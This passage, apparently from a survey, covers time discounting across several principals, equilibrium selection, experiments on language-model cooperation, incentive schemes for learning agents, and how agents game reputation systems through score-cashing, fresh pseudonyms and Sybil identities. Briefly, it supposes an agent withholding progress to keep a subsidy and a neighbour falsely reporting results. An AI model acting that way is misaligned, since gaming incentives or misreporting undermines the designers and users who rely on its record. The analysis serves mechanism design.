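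Millner and Heal argue for consistency with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who receive equal shares of an inheritance at 60. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner sees that the sisters have equal claims but unequal wealth, and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her share. But each generation decides anew how fast to extract a nation's oil, and the people who made the earlier plan may be dead. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better, though they don't claim that this makes the decisions right.

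Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) object in *Social discount rate* that weights tied to the date make consistency trivial, because a group can adopt any ranking on the first day and commit to it. They also think the outcome can be hard to defend. If one of two people cares only about the present, an efficient plan gives that person something on the first day and nothing afterwards. In the work-and-play example, the weight on play is below 0.003 by day 11, although when that day arrives, the principal who values play cares about it as much as it did about day 1.

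A group may also not need consistency. *Discounting Under Disagreement* finds that a group's consumption plans can be time-inconsistent yet stable against proposals to change them, and argues that this is attractive for public decisions.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Pareto indifference looks harmless, and it is weaker than requiring the agent to follow every unanimous preference. But people can agree for reasons that cancel out. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, imagine a couple, Ana and Bob, deciding whether to have a child. Ana would enjoy the early years and worry later, while Bob would find the early years a burden and enjoy family life later. With each person's weight in the household included, their utilities are:

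| | Early years | Later years | Discount factor for later years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.98 | −1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Bob | −0.95 | 9 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

Neither Ana nor Bob wants a child. Yet a child would give them a combined utility of 0.03 in the early years and 8 in the later ones, so the household would gain at any shared discount factor. If they swapped discount factors, both would want the child. Billot and Qu call their agreement not to have one spurious. A small change extends the example from shared preference to Pareto indifference. If Ana's utility in the early years were 0.99 and Bob's were −0.90, both would be exactly indifferent, but the household would still gain.

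Billot and Qu propose that society follow a unanimous preference only if it still holds under every exchange of discount factors among the members. Hayashi and Lombardi propose a similar test, in which each member must prefer the plan at every member's discount factor. They argue that upbringing and education shape people's patience, so a group shouldn't treat it purely as a matter of taste. Both tests, however, allow a planner to overrule everyone it serves. It would be hard to describe an assistant as acting on Ana and Bob's behalf if it told them to have a child neither of them wanted.

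### Imposing one discount factor

Pitis leaves open whether there is an objectively correct discount factor, which would remove the conflict if the agent applied it to every principal. The economists who weaken the Pareto condition reach different answers about the shared factor. Billot and Qu get a weighted average of the members' factors. Hayashi and Lombardi prove that a group that meets their test must adopt one member's factor, and that under two further conditions it must choose that factor by a generalised median. Generalised medians are a family of rules that includes taking the highest factor, the lowest or the ordinary median.

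*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) requires the planner to follow a preference only when every individual in every generation shares it. The planner can then keep a constant discount factor without ignoring anyone. If tastes differ enough and the horizon is long, this discount factor must be higher than the long-run factor of the most patient individual.

None of these discount factors would produce the best plan for work and play. With fixed weights and one discount factor for both objectives, the agent makes the same comparison every day, so it either always works or always plays. With equal weights it always plays, which is worth only 1.00 at the principals' own discount factors.

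Relaxing expected utility is another solution, at least for some choices. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers prizes that arrive at uncertain times. It shows that a group that does not have to maximise expected discounted utility can combine different degrees of patience, respect unanimity and rank prizes the same way at every delay.

### Discounting the past

Pitis also questions dynamic consistency, because it lets the preferences of the first day decide everything that follows. An agent in service for decades would be carrying out wishes that its principals no longer had. One remedy is to reset the numbers yᵢ to 1 every N steps, which makes the agent in the example play once at the start of each block. The remedy Pitis prefers is historical discounting, which changes the update to

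yᵢ ← η(yᵢγᵢ/γ) + (1 − η)wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight that principal i would get if planning started today, and η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the agent follows the original plan forever, and at η = 0 it plans afresh at every step.

With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.95, the number for play on day 2 is 0.95 × 0.556 + 0.05 ≈ 0.578. Playing that day earns 0.289 and working earns 0.3, so the agent works. The number keeps falling, but towards 0.106 instead of 0, so the agent never stops taking play into account. If η were below 0.9, the agent would play on day 2 as well.

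In a further example, the principals' wishes change during the first ten steps. The desire to play now gives way to a patient desire for occasional play, and the agent's best plan depends on η:

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
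| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first day's principals lose only 0.002, and the later ones eventually get their occasional play. But nobody can rely on the agent to keep to its original plan. Someone must also choose η, and the choice of γ now matters. In the first example, with η = 0.95, the weight on play relative to work would settle at about 0.28 if γ were 1, instead of 0.11 with γ = 0.9. Pitis regards the choice of γ as an ethical question and leaves it open.

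*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) suggests judging an agent by how well it has served each person over time. In the paper's example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food, and its score is the product of these counts. If each friend gets two of the first ten dinners, the product is 32. If one gets three and another gets one, it is 24, and if anyone gets none, it is zero. The assistant must remember past dinners to know whose turn it is, and an impatient friend's preferences don't lose weight over time.

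## Whether agents settle on the intended behaviour

The assistant that books dinners for five friends follows whatever rule its designer writes. Agents that each pursue their own reward may not do what a scheme intends, even if the intended behaviour is an equilibrium. The scheme may have other equilibria, and agents that learn by trial and error may never find the good one. A claim that a scheme makes cooperation stable can therefore mean any of the following:

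- A good equilibrium exists.
- No bad equilibrium exists, which is what a designer needs to make a goal hold in all equilibria.
- Agents that learn as they go reach the good equilibrium and stay there.

Most theorems establish only that a good equilibrium exists. Even a proof that there are no bad equilibria doesn't guarantee that learners will reach a good one, because they can circle around it indefinitely.

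### Cooperation in a repeated game

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would get more from mutual cooperation.

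In a repeated game, the same agents meet again and remember what happened. Suppose that after every round there is another with probability δ. This probability works like a discount factor, because a payoff t rounds away arrives only with probability δᵗ. Suppose also that both agents use grim trigger, the strategy of the two data sharers in the earlier example: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. The same comparison as in that example shows that cooperation holds if

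2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

This is true when δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average, and cooperating is worth 10 while defecting is worth 7. The threat is also believable, because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would have nothing to lose by defecting in it, so they would have nothing to lose in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

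Permanent defection is still a bad equilibrium when the game is repeated, for every δ. If one agent defects in every round whatever happens, the other gets 0 instead of 1 in any round where it cooperates, and its cooperation doesn't change what the first agent does later.

There are many others in between. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, says roughly that if agents are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that are possible in the game and that give each agent more than the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that floor is 1. Suppose agent 1 defects in every third round while agent 2 always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern sets off permanent defection. Agent 1 averages 7/3 and agent 2 only 4/3, but that is still more than 1. At δ = 0.9 this lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium. (At δ = 0.8 it isn't,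 because agent 2 would do better to defect just before the round in which agent 1 exploits it.)

Grim trigger is also fragile. If two agents each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and never returns. More forgiving strategies avoid this, but the agents have to agree on how forgiving to be.

### Language models in four dilemmas

Theory thus leaves open which equilibrium real agents will choose. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoopEval* with six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points.

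The models played four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 or put it into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally.

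Tewolde and colleagues compared the plain one-round games with several mechanisms, which are additions to the game that don't change the players' goals. They proved that each mechanism can support full cooperation in an equilibrium, usually through some version of grim trigger. In games with several rounds, the chance of another round was 0.8 and players saw the last three rounds, which the proofs show is enough for these equilibria. They ran every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and a score of 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

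| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | the same partners each round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | new partners each round, with their recent actions on view | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, extended record | also the records of the partners' former partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | a third party that can act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
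| Contracts | payments between players that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. With the mechanisms, scores vary widely, although each mechanism can in theory reach a score of 1. The repetition score has an uncertainty of ±0.14, so its difference from the mediation score may be partly chance, but it is too far from the plain game's score for chance to explain the difference.

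The prisoner's dilemma shows why contracts have an advantage. Suppose a contract obliges a lone defector to pay the other player 1.5, which leaves both with 1.5. Once both players have signed, cooperating earns 2 and defecting 1.5 if the other player cooperates, while cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting 1 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium after signing. The whole game still has a bad equilibrium in which players refuse to sign and then defect, but avoiding it takes only one decision, whether to sign.

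Mediation works similarly. Suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player that delegates alone. A player then never does worse by delegating than by choosing for itself. In the experiment, the models themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

Contracts pay players based on their current actions and need no record of past play, but somebody has to enforce the payments. Repetition and reputation give players a record, but nobody enforces anything. Contracts did better than repetition and reputation in this comparison. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test an enforced payment rule that depends on history, which is what a reward machine would provide.

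Contracts also led some players to pay others too much, which the average does not show. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under them, more than it could have earned from full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of selection in which all six models start with equal shares of a population. Over 1,000 steps, models that score above the average gain share and the rest lose it, as might happen if users kept switching to better-performing agents. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, selection raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99. No model learned during the simulation, so the result shows that cooperative models gained share once they mostly met each other, not that a defecting model would start cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the simulation for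 reputation, because players under that mechanism have no fixed opponent to be scored against.

Newer models have replaced all six, so the exact ranking may be out of date. The gap between what a mechanism makes possible and what agents do with it will probably persist longer.

### Why reputation did better elsewhere

The poor results for reputation are surprising, because other experiments with language models found that it works well.

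*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a donation game in which agents form random pairs each round, and one agent in each pair can give up c to give the other a larger benefit b. The agents then swap roles and change partners, and no pair meets twice. An agent that helps therefore loses c now and, if others hear about it, receives b in the next round. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when γb ≥ c, where γ is the discount factor. If nobody outside the pair learns what happened, the only equilibrium that stays stable after every history is for nobody to help.

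In their system, the recipient posts a public message about the donor, in one of five tones that range from praise to harsh criticism. Without these messages, six of eight models never helped, and the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. With them, the models helped 60% to 100% of the time, and five exceeded 90%. Models built for reasoning cooperated when cooperation was worthwhile in theory and mostly defected when the game had a known end, while some chat models cooperated even with a known end.

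Permanent defection is still an equilibrium when agents can gossip, and some groups seem to have reached it. One model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 69% cooperation with a standard error of 24 points over five runs, which suggests that some runs were near full cooperation and others near none. The runs were also short, with each agent deciding only about four times whether to help, so the experiment is better evidence that agents reach cooperation than that they maintain it.

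Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, combined gossip with the freedom to choose partners. After each encounter, an agent updated its opinion of the other and decided whether to keep the connection. This system prevented the collapse of cooperation that otherwise occurred in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing task and an investment game. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut ties with exploiters. Removing any one component lowered cooperation, sometimes to the point of collapse.

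Several design differences could explain the contrast with *CoopEval*, but patience is unlikely to be one of them. Zhu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, while *CoopEval* used a continuation probability of 0.8. But when *CoopEval* varied that probability, reputation worked slightly better at lower values.

A more likely explanation is that gossip includes a judgement of the behaviour it reports. A record of defections alone is ambiguous, because refusing to cooperate with a known cheat is recorded the same way as cheating. Suppose B defects against A because A cheated earlier. If C sees only that B defected, C may punish B for enforcing the rule. The extended record in *CoopEval* contains the missing context, but the models did worse with it. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra information became clutter, and that the models had no way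 to agree on a norm for reading the histories. Zhu and colleagues' tests support this. When they replaced the messages with a signal of 1 or 0 and didn't tell the agents which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Explaining the signals helped, though several models still did worse than with full messages.

The models' behaviour in *CoopEval* fits this account. In the reputation games, they expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their decisions. They were less cooperative towards a partner that had just cooperated than towards one with no record, so a good record brought almost no benefit. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most models defected in at least half of their first rounds, so the records were bad from the start.

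Random matching made the problem worse. An agent that can drop a bad partner doesn't have to risk its own record by punishing anyone. *CoopEval* also mixed strong and weak models in one population, while Zhu and colleagues report each model's results separately. No experiment has changed these features one at a time across both designs, so how much each one matters is unknown.

### When agents remember more

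In theory, giving agents a longer record can't eliminate a cooperative equilibrium. If the others look only at the last round, an agent gains nothing by looking further back, so an equilibrium in strategies that use only the last round remains an equilibrium. But real agents may behave differently when they see more.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same language model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven models on the same four types of dilemma and told the agents that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds of history and 21% with 80. In the other ten combinations,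 cooperation stayed at 95% or higher.

The contents of the history mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real record with an equally long one full of cooperation, much of the lost cooperation returned. Their explanation is that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and both stay in the agents' history for dozens of rounds, making further retaliation more likely. Grim trigger has a similar problem with accidental defections, although nobody told the agents to use that strategy.

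With longer histories, the agents also wrote less about future gains and more about past events and risk. To test whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. Fine-tuning raised its cooperation with 80 rounds of history by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, including three it hadn't trained on. The team chose the training examples for their reasoning, not for the action taken, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

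These results are consistent with Tewolde and colleagues' finding that repetition worked about equally well when agents saw two, three or four rounds, because the decline mostly begins with longer histories. They give designers a reason to show agents a short summary of the past. Grim trigger, for example, can be implemented with a two-state machine, without listing 80 rounds. Adding a path back to the machine's first state could let cooperation resume after an accidental defection.

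### Learning while the rewards move

Language models start with habits from their training. Agents that start without any have to discover cooperation by trial and error, which is harder when the other agents are learning too.

Adding the record to the state is enough to make standard methods work for a single learner, but not for several. The value of a good record depends on how other agents respond to it, and their responses change as they learn. Early on, no agent rewards a good record, so an agent that tries to build one learns that it brings no benefit. Building one may earn a high reward later, but by then the agent may have stopped trying.

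Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it helps to put the record into the reward itself. They placed 400 learning agents on a grid, where each played a dilemma with four neighbours and then received a rating from each of them. An agent's reputation score P is a running average of these ratings, between 0 and 1. Its reward is

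[β + (1 − β)P] × its earnings from the game,

where β is the share of the earnings that doesn't depend on reputation. Suppose β = 0.5, each neighbour cooperates, and an agent earns 1 per neighbour by cooperating or 1.3 by defecting. A defector with a reputation score of 0.1 keeps 55% of 5.2, or 2.86. A cooperator with a score of 0.75 keeps 87.5% of 4, or 3.5. (The formula has an odd side effect, since a bad reputation also shrinks an agent's losses.)

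The designers also ran a version in which agents could see reputation scores but their rewards didn't depend on them. In a mild prisoner's dilemma, cooperation reached 95% in this version and 100% when the scores affected rewards. In a harder one, the figures were 0% and 98%. Agents that learned without reputation scores never cooperated in either dilemma. This is the most direct evidence here that basing rewards on agents' history can produce cooperation even when showing them that history doesn't.

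It is less clear whether cooperation lasts. Cooperation fell at first because the agents hadn't yet learned to rate each other sensibly. It then rose to a peak and, depending on the payoffs, either held steady or slowly declined. When the temptation to defect was strong enough, agents became worse at recognising cooperators, and cooperation died out. The method also assumes that a designer can cut each agent's reward according to its neighbours' opinions, which separate owners might not accept.

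*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) uses money as the record. Two agents take turns over 20 steps, and on its turn an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to give the other 100. After 5,000 episodes of separate training, neither ever helped. Never helping is rational here, not a failure of learning, because the agents know which step they are on. They have no reason to help on the last step, so they have none on the step before it, and so on back to the first.

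Lu and colleagues then gave each agent one unit of virtual money, which has no value of its own. Before each turn, the other agent could offer its unit in exchange for help. Both agents learned to help on all ten of their turns, and each earned a total reward of 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990. An agent's balance summarises its past, since an agent that has spent its unit must earn another before it can buy help again. The result depends on enforcement as well as on this memory, because the contract forced an agent to help once the other had paid. On the last step, money is worthless and helping reduces the helper's reward by 1, so an agent that was free to choose would take the payment and not help.

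A smaller example in the same paper isolates the effect of memory on equilibria. Agent A can first give up 0.1 of its reward to increase agent B's by 1. B can then increase A's reward by 9 without losing anything. If B's choice can depend on what A did, B can adopt a strategy of helping only if A helped first. A then helps, and the expected rewards are 8.9 for A and 6 for B. If strategies can't depend on the past, A never helps in any equilibrium without randomisation, and B never gets more than 5. B's strategy works only because B loses nothing by helping. If B lost even 0.01, A would know that B wouldn't help in a game that ends there.

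### Steering learners whose rule is unknown

A designer who stands outside the game can pay learners to move towards a good equilibrium. In some games the payments can then stop.

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a stag hunt. Two agents each choose to hunt or gather. Each gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, it gets nothing and the gatherer gets 4. Both agents hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both gathering. When the other agent hunts with probability p, hunting is worth 5p on average and gathering is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so hunting is better only if p is above 2/3. If both agents start out hunting with probability 0.3, each learns to hunt less often, and they end up gathering.

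At p = 0.3, hunting is worth 1.5 and gathering 2.6, so a subsidy of more than 1.1 for hunting shifts learning towards hunting. The necessary subsidy falls as p rises, and above 2/3 the agents keep hunting without it. A temporary subsidy doesn't have this lasting effect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because defecting becomes the better choice again as soon as the subsidy stops.

The designer must still decide how much to pay and for how long, which depends on how quickly the agents learn. If the designer knew their learning rule, it could set each payment from the agents' current strategies alone. Huang and colleagues assume that the designer knows only a list of possible rules and gets a single attempt, because it can't reset real agents. The agents' reactions to past payments are then the only evidence of which rule they follow, so the best steering strategy has to depend on history.

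As with promised utility, a short summary can replace the full history. Here the summary is the designer's belief, the probability the designer gives to each learning rule after seeing the agents' reactions so far. The designer computes its strategy in advance by simulating all the rules and maximising how close the agents end up to the goal minus the total cost of payments.

In a simulated stag hunt with 500 learning steps, the agents learned either slowly (an average learning rate of 0.7) or quickly (1.0). A run succeeded if the agents ended within a small distance of the best outcome.

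| Payment strategy | Slow learners: success | Cost | Fast learners: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adjusts to the designer's belief | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer who wrongly assumes that the agents learn quickly usually fails, while wrongly assuming that they learn slowly makes the designer overpay by almost half. The belief-based strategy comes close to the right choice for both fast and slow learners.

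With many possible rules, the beliefs become too complicated to use, so Huang and colleagues split the task into two phases. A short phase uses test payments chosen to reveal the agents' rule, and a longer phase treats the most likely rule as certain. Ten agents of three possible types each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The chosen test payments identified the right combination almost every time within 30 steps, while random payments needed more than 300.

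Huang and colleagues also prove that for a common family of learning rules, a designer with enough time and large enough payments can steer the agents from almost any starting point to almost any target. The proof doesn't cover agents that anticipate how the designer will respond to them. An agent that realised the subsidy would end once it hunted reliably could hold back to keep receiving it. Some of the ten simulated agents did slow down when payments were high, but only because the researchers programmed them to.

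### Incentives that adjust when rewards change

Steering relies on a designer who knows the game's payoffs. Agents can also create incentives themselves by rewarding and penalising each other, but incentives of a fixed size stop working if the underlying rewards change.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma to show how a fixed incentive can stop working when payoffs change. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while its victim gets −3. In an earlier method called MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. For these payoffs, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation the better choice. If all payoffs grow tenfold, the dilemma is the same but the token must be worth at least 10, so agents that still use the old value go back to defecting.

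Their own method, DRIVE, uses differences in reward instead:

1. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

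If one agent keeps exploiting another, the defector reports 0, and the victim, whose average has fallen to −3, replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's reward becomes −3, and the victim's becomes −3 + 3 = 0. This swaps their payoffs, so cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. If all payoffs grow tenfold, the differences do too, so the payoffs still swap.

The reward is history-dependent because the reply uses an average over past steps. This averaging makes the penalty milder for a first offence. If the victim has averaged −1 through mutual cooperation, its reply to a first defection is about −1, and the defector ends up with about −1, the same as if it had cooperated. The full swap applies only after the victim has been exploited long enough to pull down its average.

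Altmann and colleagues trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game for two or four agents, and an apple harvest for twelve, while rewards grew steadily, shrank, jumped or oscillated. With DRIVE, agents kept cooperating under all four patterns, except for brief dips when oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE had done about as well with constant rewards, but it failed in almost every case once they changed. Altmann and colleagues note in a shorter version of the paper that scaling each agent's rewards to a standard range keeps learning steady but leaves the dilemma in place, so the agents still learn to defect.

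The proofs show that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice, but they don't show that learning agents will converge on it. They also assume that rewards change the same way for every agent. If only one agent's sensor wore out, the differences would be between numbers on different scales. Every agent also has to report honestly. Because an agent's reward depends on the lowest reply it receives, one neighbour that falsely claims to be doing badly can penalise an agent that has exploited nobody.

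## How agents exploit a record of past behaviour

An agent that lies about its results corrupts the record used to set its neighbours' rewards. Agents can also exploit a record without lying, by choosing when to behave well and under which name. Most of the evidence concerns salespeople and website users, but a software agent that maximises its reward has the same incentives.

### Building a score and cashing it in

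The following model is invented, not taken from the literature. In each round, an agent either does a job honestly or cheats. It has a reputation score s between 0 and 1, and it earns s times a full round's pay. The score then moves a fraction a of the way towards the latest result x, which is 0 if the designer detects a cheat and 1 otherwise:

s′ = (1 − a)s + ax.

One detected cheat lowers the next round's score by a, the one after that by a(1 − a), and so on. With discount factor g, the agent loses

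ga + g²a(1 − a) + g³a(1 − a)² + … = ga/(1 − g(1 − a)).

For a = 0.1 and g = 0.95, that comes to 0.095/0.145, or about 0.66 of a round's pay. If cheating saves the agent 0.2 of a round's pay, the designer must detect a little over 30% of cheats to make honesty worthwhile.

Without discounting, the loss would be exactly one round's pay for any a, so a only determines how soon the loss comes. An agent exploits this delay when it builds a good score and then cheats. With five rounds left, cheating once costs the agent 0.36 of a round's pay, and if it is about to leave, cheating costs nothing. An agent with a full score that cheats in every round from now on still collects 6.9 rounds' pay in present value.

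The penalty for cheating also doesn't depend on the size of the job. If a job is ten times the usual size, cheating on it may save the agent 2, while the penalty is still at most 0.66. An agent can therefore earn a good score on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. Counting the large job as ten results would raise the penalty to about 4.3.

Another weakness of a score that averages all past results equally is that each new result matters less as the record grows. At the same discount factor, cheating once loses an agent 0.86 after ten rounds but only 0.16 after a hundred. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) describes a similar pattern in models of careers, where people work too hard while employers are still judging their ability and not hard enough once those judgements are difficult to change.

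Letting a departing agent sell its name can give it something to lose by cheating, a possibility that the economist Steven Tadelis has analysed. In the model above, a name with a full score is worth 6.9 rounds' pay more than one with a score of 0. Cheating once lowers the sale price by a tenth of that, so the agent loses 0.66 rounds' pay after discounting, the same as if it had stayed. However, a buyer that plans to cheat in every round gains as much from the score as an honest buyer, so a dishonest agent may well buy the name.

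### Starting again under a new name

If registering is free, an agent with a bad score can drop its name and return as a newcomer. If newcomers start with a score of s₀, an agent can cheat and re-register every round and still earn s₀ per round. When s₀ is 1, it can do this without penalty. Even if the designer detects every cheat, a newcomer does better this way than by working honestly whenever cheating saves it more than 0.66(1 − s₀) per round. A starting score of 0.5 therefore halves the deterrent. A starting score of 0 restores it in full, but an honest newcomer then loses 6.9 rounds' pay while its score catches up.

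*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In its model, players meet random partners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

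Full cooperation is an equilibrium when names are permanent, because players can punish anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can take new names for free, they could instead apply grim trigger to the whole group, but then one player's mistake or prank would permanently end cooperation for everyone.

The arrangement that survives mistakes makes newcomers pay dues. A newcomer cooperates, and an established player who meets one defects with probability q. This probability must be high enough to deter established players from defecting against each other, which gains them 1. A defector would have to return as a newcomer, if it were still in the game, which has probability 1 − α. It would then lose 2q if it met an established player, and it would miss the chance to gain q if it met a newcomer. In a large group with few mistakes, the gain and the loss balance when

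1 = (1 − α)[2(1 − α) + α]q = (1 − α)(2 − α)q.

At α = 0.1, q is about 0.58. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, so with the dues the group earns about 5% less than it would under full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where mistakes happen, provided α is below 0.3. Established players must do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to start again as a newcomer. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to let established players take from newcomers, because they gain part of what the newcomers lose. Having newcomers build trust through low-stakes games wastes more. Online trading of cards for the game Magic had a form of dues, in which the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

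### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

A designer could make the score move faster, hold pay back, or charge for entry. The table shows what each change does in the invented model when g = 0.95. Amounts are in rounds of full pay. The last column compares an honest newcomer who stays indefinitely with an agent that gets full pay promptly from the first round.

| Rule | Cost of a detected cheat if the agent stays | Cost if it leaves | Honest newcomer's loss |
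|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, newcomers start at 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Faster score, a = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.9 |
| a = 0.1, pay held for three rounds | 3.3 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| a = 0.1, newcomers start at 1 and pay a fee of 6.9 | 0.66 | 0 | 6.9 |

A faster score helps most newcomers catch up sooner, but it hurts those whose honest work the designer misjudges. At a = 0.5, a newcomer has a score of 0.75 after two good results, but only 0.25 if the designer mistakes the second for a cheat. If the designer misjudges 5% of honest results, the faster score raises the standard deviation of an established agent's score from 0.05 to 0.13. It also doesn't deter cheating by agents that are about to leave.

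Held-back pay does deter them. In the third row, each round's pay arrives three rounds late, and an agent forfeits everything it is still owed if the designer catches it cheating. Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, supports delay more generally because pay should depend on later information that reveals something about earlier work. He considers it clearly unsound that executives in the 1990s could sell their stock options so quickly.

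The delay hurts newcomers who need money soon. With a discount factor of 0.8, pay that arrives three rounds late is worth about half as much. If the designer wrongly accuses an agent with a full score, the agent also loses 2.7 rounds' pay, in addition to the damage to its score. A designer that keeps forfeited pay has a reason to make such accusations.

Paying in advance and reclaiming the money later would spare newcomers the wait, but it can also reduce performance. Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024) describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships, in which researchers randomised whether $66 million in bonuses was paid before or after the sales. Prepayment lowered total sales. Of the two groups of car models, the drop came from the one with the smaller bonus.

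The entry fee of 6.9 equals the most that an agent with a ruined score could gain by returning with a full one. A lower fee might stop an agent from re-registering after one cheat, but the agent could still cheat many times and then pay once. For an honest newcomer who stays, the fee costs as much as starting with a score of 0. A newcomer who wants to stay for only five rounds wouldn't join, because they would pay 6.9 to earn at most 5. If newcomers started with a score of 0 instead, this one would earn about 0.9.

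Fees also exclude poorer people. Friedman and Resnick consider players who gain 10 in total from joining but value money differently. If a fee matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor, it must exceed 100 to stop a rich player from defecting to gain 1, but poor players will stay away at any fee above 10. Returning the fees to the players as a group would remove the average cost, but it would also give people a reason to stay after they had lost interest.

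Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once for a given community. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and signs the identifier without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The other members can then distrust anyone without one, and honest newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment before they are trusted.

### Using several names at once

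An agent can also hold several names at the same time to exploit any rule that treats each name as a separate agent. If a site suspends an account after three detected cheats, an agent with ten accounts can be caught twenty times, twice on each account, without a suspension.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this manipulation its usual name and showed how difficult it is to prevent without a trusted authority. One possible defence is to give each identity a task that needs a separate computer, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest participant can pass as ten participants. All identities must also take the test at the same time, or one computer can pass it repeatedly under different names.

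Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network accepts anyone three members vouch for. An attacker with four times the weakest participant's resources can create three identities that pass the test, and these can then vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that large networks without an authority can't prevent such attacks under realistic conditions. He adds that some networks depend on an authority without acknowledging it, for example when they identify computers by internet addresses that a central body allocates.

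### Inflating each other's records

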